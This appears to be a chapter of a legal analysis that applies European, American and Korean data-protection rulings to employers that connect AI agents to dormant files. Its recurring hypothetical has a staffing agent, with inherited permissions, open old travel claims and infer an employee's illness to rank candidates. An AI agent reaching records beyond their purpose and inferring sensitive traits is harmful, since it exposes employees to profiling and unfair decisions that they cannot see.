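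Digi went to court in Budapest, which put questions to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) treats the two rules separately. Copying the data counted as further processing, but the compatibility test applies only if the purpose has changed. Digi argued that its purpose hadn't changed, because it made the copy to keep subscribers' data accessible. The CJEU worked from the Budapest court's description of Digi's purpose as running tests and correcting errors. It then looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between that purpose and the customers' contracts, and saw one, because errors in a customer database can disrupt the service customers pay for, and customers would expect their provider to correct them.

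Processing that starts lawfully can become unlawful once the organisation no longer needs the data, and the organisation must be able to show that it still needs it. Digi said it had failed to delete the copy through an oversight, but the Court considered that irrelevant.

Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that in March 2023 the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage. The authority then set a new fine of 80 million forints, partly for poor security, including a vulnerability that had been publicly known for nine years.

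An agent's search index is also a second copy of data, at least where the employer itself stores the passages and vectors. By analogy with Digi, the purpose of the index needs to be closely linked to the purpose of each file in it.

The part of the ruling on storage probably matters more for dormant files. Many of them still exist only because nobody got round to deleting them, an excuse the Court rejected. An index left over from a pilot would be most like Digi's test database.

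The Budapest court also found that Digi had no direct purpose for the copy by the end, yet had not broken purpose limitation. On that view, keeping an unused file can breach storage limitation, while purpose limitation applies when somebody uses the file for something else. An employer could therefore collect every file for a lawful purpose, break no rule on reuse for ten years, and still be holding most of the files unlawfully when it connects an agent.

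According to Halász, the Budapest court also considered that meeting even one of the five compatibility factors may be enough. This conclusion is more doubtful, because Article 6(4) requires the controller to take all five into account, and the CJEU itself looked at more than the link between the purposes. An employer could use the Budapest court's approach to defend almost any reuse, since data such as a rail fare isn't sensitive on its face.

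### An archive that could not delete

In June 2017, Berlin's data protection authority inspected Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company with about 163,000 homes. It found an electronic archive of tenants' documents with no means of removing those the company no longer needed. The documents included salary statements, bank statements, extracts from employment contracts, and tax and health insurance data. The authority asked the company to erase the documents by the end of the year. Unlike Digi, which had forgotten to delete data, Deutsche Wohnen replied that deletion was impossible for technical and legal reasons. It later said it would build a new system. When the inspectors returned in March 2019, the company told them it had taken the old archive out of service and would soon move the data.

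In October 2019 the Berlin data protection authority fined a real estate company €14,385,000 for breaches between May 2018 and March 2019, and added 15 fines of €3,000 to €17,000 for keeping particular tenants' data. The European Data Protection Board republished the authority's statement as *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection Imposes Fine on Real Estate Company* (2019). In it, Maja Smoltczyk, then the commissioner, says that her office often came across such "data graveyards". The authority penalised the company for keeping files, without finding that anybody had put them to a new use. It set the main fine at about half the maximum because it couldn't prove that the company had misused the data.

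Nearly seven years of litigation followed. A Berlin court first threw the fine out, because German law required the authority to attribute the offence to a particular person, such as a director. In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU held that an authority can fine a company directly, without identifying such a person, and that the company is liable for infringements by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business. According to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*, a controller can also be fined for the actions of its processor, a firm that handles data on the controller's instructions. A fine requires intent or negligence.

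On 9 June 2026, the Berlin Regional Court confirmed that Deutsche Wohnen had breached the GDPR but cut the main fine from €14.5 million to €900,000. The judgment was not final, and both sides could appeal, according to MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026). Each side presented the judgment as a victory. The authority's press release, BlnBDI's *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), omits the new amount but reports that the court found breaches of data minimisation and storage limitation. It also reports that the court considered it reasonable and technically possible for the company to have deleted former tenants' data on time.

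Latham & Watkins, the company's lawyers, give its side of the case in *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026). Deutsche Wohnen had spent over €4 million on replacing the archive by the time the GDPR applied. Tax authorities and auditors required it to keep many of the same documents in a form that nobody could alter. The data were kept secure, and nobody outside the company had gained access to them. The court still thought that the project, begun in 2016, could have finished sooner. Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, also reports that the court gave the company credit for cooperating and working on a compliant system.

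Deutsche Wohnen could at least say that it had blocked access to the old data. An employer that connects its archive to an agent can't say this, because it has made the documents easier to reach than they have been for years. If the employer moved the 2021 travel claims out of the staffing agent's reach, it would have a defence similar to Deutsche Wohnen's.

The requirement of fault seems unlikely to protect an employer whose agent picks its own searches, even though no manager intended the agent to open the claims. Regulators in several countries have published warnings that agents reuse files in unexpected ways, and an employer that ignored those warnings would struggle to show that it had taken care.

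The company spent more than four times as much on its new system as it had to pay under the reduced fine. An employer that compared only those two figures might decide to keep its old files, although a court could be much harsher on one that had made no effort.

### Managers' notes on a shared drive

Team leaders at the Nuremberg service centre of the clothing company Hennes and Mauritz (H&M) held a "Welcome Back Talk" with employees who returned from holiday or sick leave, even after short absences. From at least 2014, in many cases, they wrote down what people had done on holiday and their symptoms and diagnoses. Some managers added details about family problems and religious beliefs that they had heard in casual conversation. The company stored the notes on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read some of them. It used the notes, together with detailed records of people's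 work, to build profiles for decisions about their employment.

This came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the notes to the whole company for several hours and the press reported it. Hamburg's data protection authority, which was responsible because the company's registered office is there, ordered H&M to freeze the drive and hand over its contents, about 60 gigabytes. It questioned numerous witnesses and fined the company €35,258,707.95. H&M apologised and agreed to compensate the employees, according to the authority's statement in the EDPB's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020).

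The statement cites no article of the GDPR, so the case can't count as a ruling on purpose limitation specifically. The authority objected mainly to the combination of private details with records of people's work, which it called a particularly intensive intrusion on their rights. Something similar happens in the staffing example, where an employer ends up using a supposed illness to decide who gets a project.

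The main difference is effort. H&M's managers had to hold the talks, write the notes and maintain them for years, which left a drive full of evidence. An agent with access to calendars, travel claims and chat could assemble a similar profile on request and leave no file behind. The employer in the staffing example never set out to profile anyone, which might reduce a fine but would not help the employee.

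An agent also makes existing notes like H&M's more dangerous. If one of those 50 managers had asked an assistant with inherited permissions who could take on more work, the answer might well have included a diagnosis from five years earlier. A configuration error lasting a few hours would matter more too. People browsing a drive can read only part of it in that time, but an indexing program could copy all of it, and the copy might outlast the error if the index didn't pick up the corrected permissions.

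The Digi case came to light through a hacker and the H&M case through a technical mistake, not because anyone had checked how the companies used their data. A hacker or a technical mistake is much less likely to draw attention to a ranked list of names.

### When a name reveals sexual orientation

At H&M, team leaders had written employees' diagnoses down. The law is harder to apply when a sensitive fact appears in no file and someone has to infer it. The leading ruling on this arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests. The country's ethics commission published most of each declaration on its website, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. A man known in the case as OT had not filed a declaration and challenged the commission's decision against him.

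A name is not sensitive in itself, but the law firm Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* explains that first names usually reveal a person's sex, so the names of two spouses together reveal their likely sexual orientation. The Lithuanian court asked whether this made the names special category data.

In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that data count as special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR if they are liable to reveal sexual orientation indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". There was a reasonable argument for a narrower reading. Article 9 covers data "revealing" race, politics, religion or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a more direct connection, so the rule for health might cover a medical record but not data that only hint at an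 illness. The Court rejected this reading. The GDPR's own definition of health data refers to data that "reveal" someone's health status, and the Court thought that distinguishing between kinds of sensitive data would undermine the high level of protection the law is meant to provide.

That describes fairly well what an agent does with old files. The Court also relied on the definition of health data, so the employer in the staffing example can't easily reply that the ruling was only about sexual orientation. However, the formal answer is narrower than the reasoning. It concerns a public authority that publishes data on its website, which is different from an employer that keeps a form on an internal drive.

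### How far the ruling reaches into office files

Taken literally, the Court's reasoning could cover a large part of any document store. These invented examples show how much the strength of the deduction varies:

| Office record | Possible deduction | How safe it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A man's emergency contact form naming his husband | Sexual orientation | Almost certain |
| Request for a halal meal at a conference | Religion | Fairly safe |
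| Expense claim listing insulin | Diabetes | Fairly safe, unless it was for a relative |
| Regular absence on Friday afternoons | Religion | Weak |
| Rail fare to a town with a specialist hospital | Illness | Very weak |

The emergency contact form is almost the same case as OT, and an employer should treat it as special category data. The rail fare is a much weaker case. If it were special category data merely because somebody could guess at an illness from it, the accounts team would need an exception under Article 9 before paying for the ticket. It is hard to believe that the Court intended this, but it didn't say how likely a deduction has to be.

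One option is to classify data by the task they are used for. A rail fare would be ordinary data when the accounts team pays the claim, but health data when an agent uses it to judge who will be available for two years. This gives sensible results in both cases and fits data protection law, which generally looks at each use separately. Its weakness is that the Court asked what the data were liable to reveal, and did not discuss whether the ethics commission wanted to know anyone's sexual orientation. A court could therefore treat an employer's innocent intentions as irrelevant.

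A court could also consider what else the reader holds. In the invented figures used earlier, illness was far more likely given all three records than given the travel claims alone. When the accounts team held the claims and whoever allots parking spaces held the parking request, nobody was likely to compare them. A single agent that can search both makes each more revealing, even though neither file has changed. The Court came close to this point when it considered whether the Lithuanian law was proportionate, observing that people could combine the published details into a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life, which made the interference more serious.

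If that is right, an employer can't rely on classifying its files once. Whether a parking request counts as health data would depend on which other records the agent can reach, so each new connector could change its classification. This is a good legal reason to keep data sources separate, apart from purpose limitation.

The Court was not asked about deductions that turn out to be false, and the judgment doesn't deal with them. A man could be wrongly taken to be gay because his partner's name is female in one country and male in another, just as the staffing agent could mistake a hospital visitor for a patient. It would be odd if the healthy employee had less protection than the ill one, since the employer holds the same three records about both and treats them in the same way. Both can probably rely on Article 9.

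### Patient records and a new app

Digi's test was lawful while it lasted, but the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust in London, had more trouble with its own test. In September 2015, it agreed to give DeepMind, Google's AI company, about 1.6 million partial patient records to test an app for detecting acute kidney injury. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the records identified people the trust had treated in the previous five years.

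In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, the British law before the GDPR. Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017), a copy of the regulator's announcement, lists several shortcomings, including that the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) records that the trust had to sign an undertaking to change its practices.

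The ICO did not fine the Royal Free. Under the old law, it could only fine for a breach of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and A&O Shearman doubted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) that this one was. The GDPR has no such threshold. Under Article 83, damage is one of several factors an authority weighs when deciding on a fine, and Deutsche Wohnen was fined although nobody had misused its tenants' data.

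Digi was repairing a database that served the customers whose data it copied, whereas the Royal Free was testing a new product that many of the 1.6 million patients would presumably never need. A pilot of an AI agent is more like the hospital's test. An employer that connects an agent to fifteen years of mail to see what it can do is using everyone's messages to evaluate software, and most of the people who wrote them will have heard nothing about it. The employer still needs to tell them, even though the agent may bring real benefits, as the hospital's product could have for kidney patients.

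A separate independent review treated DeepMind as a processor and the trust as the controller, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. By the same reasoning, an employer that lets a supplier try an agent on its files would normally remain responsible for those files.

### The Commission's contract with Microsoft

Only one of the six cases includes an explicit finding that an organisation failed to run a compatibility test, and that organisation was the European Commission. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions under a regulation with much the same principles as the GDPR, opened an investigation into the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021 and issued its decision on 8 March 2024.

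The annex to the EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) lists the breaches. The Commission's licence agreement did not set out clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, so the purposes were not "specified and explicit". The Commission had also failed to ensure that Microsoft acted only on the Commission's documented instructions, and to assess whether the purposes of further processing were compatible with the original ones. Other findings concerned transfers of data outside Europe. The EDPS reprimanded the Commission without fining it and gave it until 9 December 2024 to comply. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

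The supervisor closed its own proceedings on 11 July 2025. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, accepted that the Commission had now specified the types of data and the purposes, and had given Microsoft binding instructions. He also accepted that the Commission had taken steps to keep the purposes clear if Microsoft changed how its services worked.

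The dispute was about what Microsoft might do with personal data from the Commission's use of its software, not what officials might do with one another's old files. The closure letter doesn't mention Copilot or any other AI search tool. An employer therefore can't cite the closure as approval for connecting an agent to Microsoft 365. The Norwegian and Dutch assessments did examine Copilot, but they gave advice and imposed no penalties.

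Some of the supervisor's reasoning also applies to AI agents. It faulted the Commission for not linking types of data to purposes. An employer might record that it holds expense claims, calendars and project reports, and that it uses an agent for staffing, budgeting and answering clients. By the supervisor's standard, it would also have to record which of those files the agent may use for which of those tasks, which nobody has done for most general assistants.

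The supervisor also treated the missing assessment as a breach in its own right, so it did not first have to prove that a particular reuse was incompatible. That could help the employee in the staffing example, who might never be able to show that the agent had inferred an illness. It would be much easier to show that the employer had never asked whether travel claims were a proper source for staffing decisions.

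The European Data Protection Supervisor expected the purposes to stay fixed when the product changed. NTNU found this hard when Microsoft kept adding functions to Copilot. The Commission has more bargaining power than a university, but it still needed 16 months from the decision to the closure of the case.

Even so, the Commission could solve much of its problem by contract, because the unclear purposes were its supplier's. An employer's problems with an agent come mostly from its own staff and from how the software handles their requests. A rule in the staff handbook would not have kept the travel claims out of the staffing decision, because the manager never asked the agent for those claims.

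## Rulings and lawsuits outside Europe on data put to new uses

The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation, so American regulators usually can't ask whether a private company has used data for an incompatible purpose, as European authorities can. Some states have stricter rules. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which has fully covered employees since 2023, limits businesses to uses that are proportionate to the purpose of collection or compatible with its context.

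In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main national regulator of how companies reuse data. It acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people, for instance by breaking a promise. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC orders discussed here all protected consumers, not employees.

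### A security number used for advertising

In 2013, Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts. According to the FTC, more than 140 million people gave one between 2014 and 2019. Twitter didn't mention that it would also let advertisers target particular people by matching these details with data the advertisers already had. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million.

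Twitter had to pay because it was already under a 2011 order not to misrepresent how it protected users' information. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022), the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. A company with no earlier violation could have done the same thing and only been ordered to stop.

The FTC's case against Twitter resembles a purpose limitation case, because Twitter named one purpose for the data and used it for another. But the FTC's claim depended on Twitter's misleading statement. If an American employer's expenses form says "we use this information only to repay you", the employer breaks that promise when its AI staffing agent reads the form. If the form gives no purpose, the reuse is much harder to call deceptive, whereas in Europe the obvious purpose counts even if nobody wrote it down. American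 companies therefore have some reason to say little about why they collect data.

### Data kept for years

Two of the orders rest on a stricter law that limits how long companies may keep data about children under 13. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they collected children's data without proper parental consent and kept it indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it. Under the 2022 settlement, they paid $1.5 million and may keep a child's data for no more than a year after the child last uses the app.

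Amazon also kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for improving Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept transcripts in some of its databases even when parents asked it to delete the recordings. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop creating or improving any data product with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

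No such special law applied to Blackbaud, which sells donor-management software to charities. In 2020, an attacker stole data on millions of people from the company. Mondaq's *FTC brings first standalone Section 5 unfairness claims for unreasonable data retention* reports that Blackbaud had kept some of this data for years longer than necessary, including data from former and prospective customers. As the title indicates, this was the first time the FTC treated excessive retention as an unfair practice in its own right.

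The Blackbaud order is the most useful of the FTC's orders for dormant files, because an unfairness claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, although Blackbaud had also broken its own retention policy. The final order (FTC, 2024) requires the company to delete data it no longer needs to serve its customers. It must also publish a schedule that gives the purpose, business need and deletion date for customers' backup files, according to comments by the privacy group EPIC. An employer that drew up such a schedule for its own files would have much of the inventory that European regulators recommend.

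### Deleting what a company built from the data

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on, but activated it automatically for everyone outside three American states and the European Union. The FTC also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

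The 2021 settlement included no fine. Instead, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* requires three kinds of deletion:

1. within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
2. within 90 days, all "face embeddings", meaning data such as vectors derived from images of faces, unless the user has expressly consented to them;
3. within 90 days, any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' biometric information.

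Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier settlements, but both had kept the algorithms they developed with the data. WW and Kurbo later had to destroy models built with children's data.

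### What an agent leaves behind

An agent that only reads files doesn't change its language model, so there is no model to delete. But it may leave the employer with an index of vectors, saved summaries, and notes in the agent's memory such as "limited availability for health reasons". Whether an order like the one against Everalbum would cover these depends on the order's wording.

An older order went further. In 2019 the FTC required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data through a Facebook app, to destroy the data and "any information or work product" that originated from it, as quoted by Digiday. Applied to a staffing agent that had read the travel claims, the two approaches would give these results:

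| What remains | "Models or algorithms" | "Any information or work product" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vectors in the search index | Not covered, unless the order names them separately | Covered |
| Saved summary of the claims | Not covered | Covered |
| Note about the employee's health | Not covered | Covered |
| Ranked list of candidates | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The language model | Not covered, because it learned nothing from the claims | Not covered, for the same reason |

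The wider wording suits agents better, but an employer can comply only if it knows which notes came from which files. Amazon's leftover transcripts suggest that even a company with excellent engineers can lose track of copies. Labels that follow data from one document to the next, like those in Microsoft's FIDES system, would help.

Deletion is also a weaker deterrent for an employer using agents than for a company training a model, because the employer can rebuild a destroyed index from the same files, perhaps overnight, while the company loses the work that went into the model. The Everalbum order addresses this problem for faces. Before creating a new face embedding, the company must tell the user all the purposes it will use the information for, separately from its privacy policy, and get express consent. A comparable rule for an employer's files would bar expense records from going back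 into any index that staffing agents can search. Deletion also does not return a project to an employee once it has gone to someone else.

### A chatbot made from private messages

South Korea has a general rule of purpose limitation, and its Personal Information Protection Commission applied that rule to an AI product in April 2021. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran two apps, one of which gave dating advice, where people uploaded their chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman.

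Scatter Lab trained a model on the messages without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies. An office agent does something similar when it retrieves old mail to answer a question. The commission considered both uses outside the purpose for which Scatter Lab had collected the messages, so the company would have exceeded that purpose even if it had not trained a model.

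The apps' privacy terms mentioned developing new services, but the commission held that users could not have foreseen a chatbot from that phrase. European authorities similarly consider "future research" too vague. The commission fined the company 103.3 million won, about $93,000. Every uploaded chat also contained messages from someone else, who may never have heard of either app. Similarly, people who email an organisation may not know that it has connected an agent to its mailboxes.

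### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

The US government's files are subject to a stricter law than most private companies' files. The Privacy Act of 1974 prohibits a federal agency from disclosing a record about someone without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies.

An agency may disclose a record for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency must publish its routine uses in advance. The definition resembles the European compatibility test, but an agency can publish a broadly worded use and rely on it for years.

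An agency may also let its own staff see a record if they currently need it for their duties, regardless of the record's original purpose. If the staffing manager worked for a federal agency, the agency would have to explain why planning a project requires somebody's travel claims, and inherited permissions alone would not be a sufficient reason.

The Act covers only systems from which an agency retrieves records by a person's name or another identifier, a limit that could matter for AI agents. A large store of old email that staff search by subject may fall outside it, although an AI agent's follow-up search for an employee's name is the kind of retrieval the Act was meant to cover.

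### Access to Social Security records

The largest recent test of these rules concerns access by people rather than AI agents. On 20 January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to make government technology more efficient. Its staff asked the Social Security Administration for access to identifiable records, including bank details, tax information and medical histories. Career officials resisted and resigned, and a new acting head granted the access. An appeal judge wrote in an opinion that DOGE's access was wider than that of "all but the few most experienced and trusted" employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*.

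Two unions and an association of retired people sued. In April 2025 a district judge barred DOGE staff from the identifiable records and ordered them to delete what they had. Michigan Public (2025) reports that trained staff could still use anonymised data. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction while the government appealed.

On 10 April 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit voted nine to six to set aside the injunction in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. The nine judges disagreed about why. Six relied on the Supreme Court's earlier intervention. Only three reasoned that the harm could be repaired later, by damages or by an order to destroy the data and any "work derived from such data". That phrase would cover summaries and indexes as well as models.

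A different group of nine judges held that the plaintiffs could sue, although they hadn't originally alleged that DOGE had misused anything. The government had argued that it can't matter which government employee reads a record. The court replied that a psychiatrist who gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor causes the patient a real injury, even if the journal never leaves the office.

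These judges also rejected two arguments that had counted against the plaintiffs in a similar case. They held that people can suffer an intrusion without knowing about it, and even when their record is one of millions in a database. An employee whose old files an agent has searched could use both points. However, the judges decided only who may bring a case, not whether the access was illegal.

By then, the data had apparently gone further than the government had told the courts. In January 2026 the government admitted that DOGE had shared Social Security data through an unauthorised outside server, and that team members might have agreed to give data to a political group that wanted to overturn election results. The appeal court called these admissions "alarming". If the group received the data, records that people had supplied to get benefits would have been used to challenge elections.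 A whistleblower's separate claim that a former DOGE member took data to a new job remains unproven.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026) then allowed the plaintiffs to demand evidence. In its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), the Social Security Administration objected that it no longer had a DOGE team and that the complaint was about access, not misuse. On 26 June, the judge refused to withdraw the permission in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* (2026). There appears to have been no final ruling since. In November another group sued for the agency's communications with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (2026).

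### A ruling on personnel records

A parallel case has gone further, and its facts are closer to the staffing example. The Office of Personnel Management holds records on tens of millions of federal employees, applicants and pensioners. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that the agency had broken the Privacy Act by giving DOGE staff broad access to them. According to the Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the agency had breached both the limits on disclosure and the duty to keep records secure.

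The government said DOGE needed the records, which included medical files and background checks, to modernise the workforce. According to Rogelberg's *Judge* (2026), a report for Fortune, Cote answered that earlier modernisation projects had managed without such data and that the government had never connected the access with what DOGE staff actually did. In EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the plaintiffs had also asked her to stop the office from using a "need to be prepared" for future events as a reason to give its employees access. Employers rely on much the same reason when they connect a general assistant to everything in case the access proves useful.

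Judge Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. According to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026), the government says it found no evidence that anyone extracted the data, but the plaintiffs still want any remaining copies deleted.

Other courts have not reached the same result. In March 2026, the government won a case about Treasury payment data on procedural grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). In a case about the Labor Department and two other agencies, a judge refused to rule for either side without a fuller examination of the facts. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* describes a dispute over whether DOGE staff counted as the agencies' employees.

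### How the reuse came to light

| Case | What exposed the problem | When | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scatter Lab | The chatbot's replies | Around January 2021 | Fine, April 2021 |
| Everalbum | A report by NBC News | 2019 | Final order, 2021 |
| Twitter | The company's own disclosure | 2019 | Penalty, 2022 |
| Blackbaud | A cyberattack | 2020 | Final order, 2024 |
| Personnel records | A dispute over access, then a lawsuit | February 2025 | Ruling, October 2026; no remedy yet |
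| Social Security | A dispute over access, then a lawsuit | February 2025 | No final ruling |

The date of Twitter's disclosure comes from Pixel Envy's blog post *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising*. The table leaves out the Kurbo and Alexa cases because it is unclear what first alerted the FTC. Hundreds of children who corrected their ages to under 13 kept their access to Kurbo until FTC staff contacted the company. Journalists reported in 2019 that Amazon workers were listening to Alexa recordings, but the FTC's case four years later was mainly about failures to delete them.

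Even after exposure, most cases took two to four years to reach an outcome. At that pace, the two-year project in the staffing example would be finished or nearly finished before anyone ruled on how the employer had chosen its staff. Scatter Lab's case was much faster, partly because Iruda's replies to strangers included fragments of real conversations, a kind of evidence that a ranked list does not contain.

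The penalties and orders also cover a fairly narrow range of conduct. Companies had misled people, kept data too long or broken a law about children, and a government office had let people see records without showing any need for them. None of the decisions depended on a sensitive fact that software had inferred from scattered, ordinary records.

The DOGE disputes became public quickly because the new staff had to ask for access, and officials who understood what the records were for could refuse and resign. An agent with inherited permissions does not ask for access, so nobody in the accounts team had a chance to object when the agent opened the 2021 travel claims.
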